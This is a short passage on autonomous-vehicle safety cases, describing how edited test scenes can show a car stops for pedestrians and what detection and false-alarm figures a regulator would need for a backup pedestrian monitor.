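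A manufacturer could still include explanations in a safety case. Suppose it claims that its car stops for people who step out from behind parked vehicles. It might start with the results of thousands of test scenes, then edit the pedestrian out of those scenes and show that the car drives on. That is evidence that the car stopped for the pedestrian and not for the parked vehicle. If a monitor is used to catch pedestrians the detector misses, the regulator would need the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates and the number of cases that both missed.
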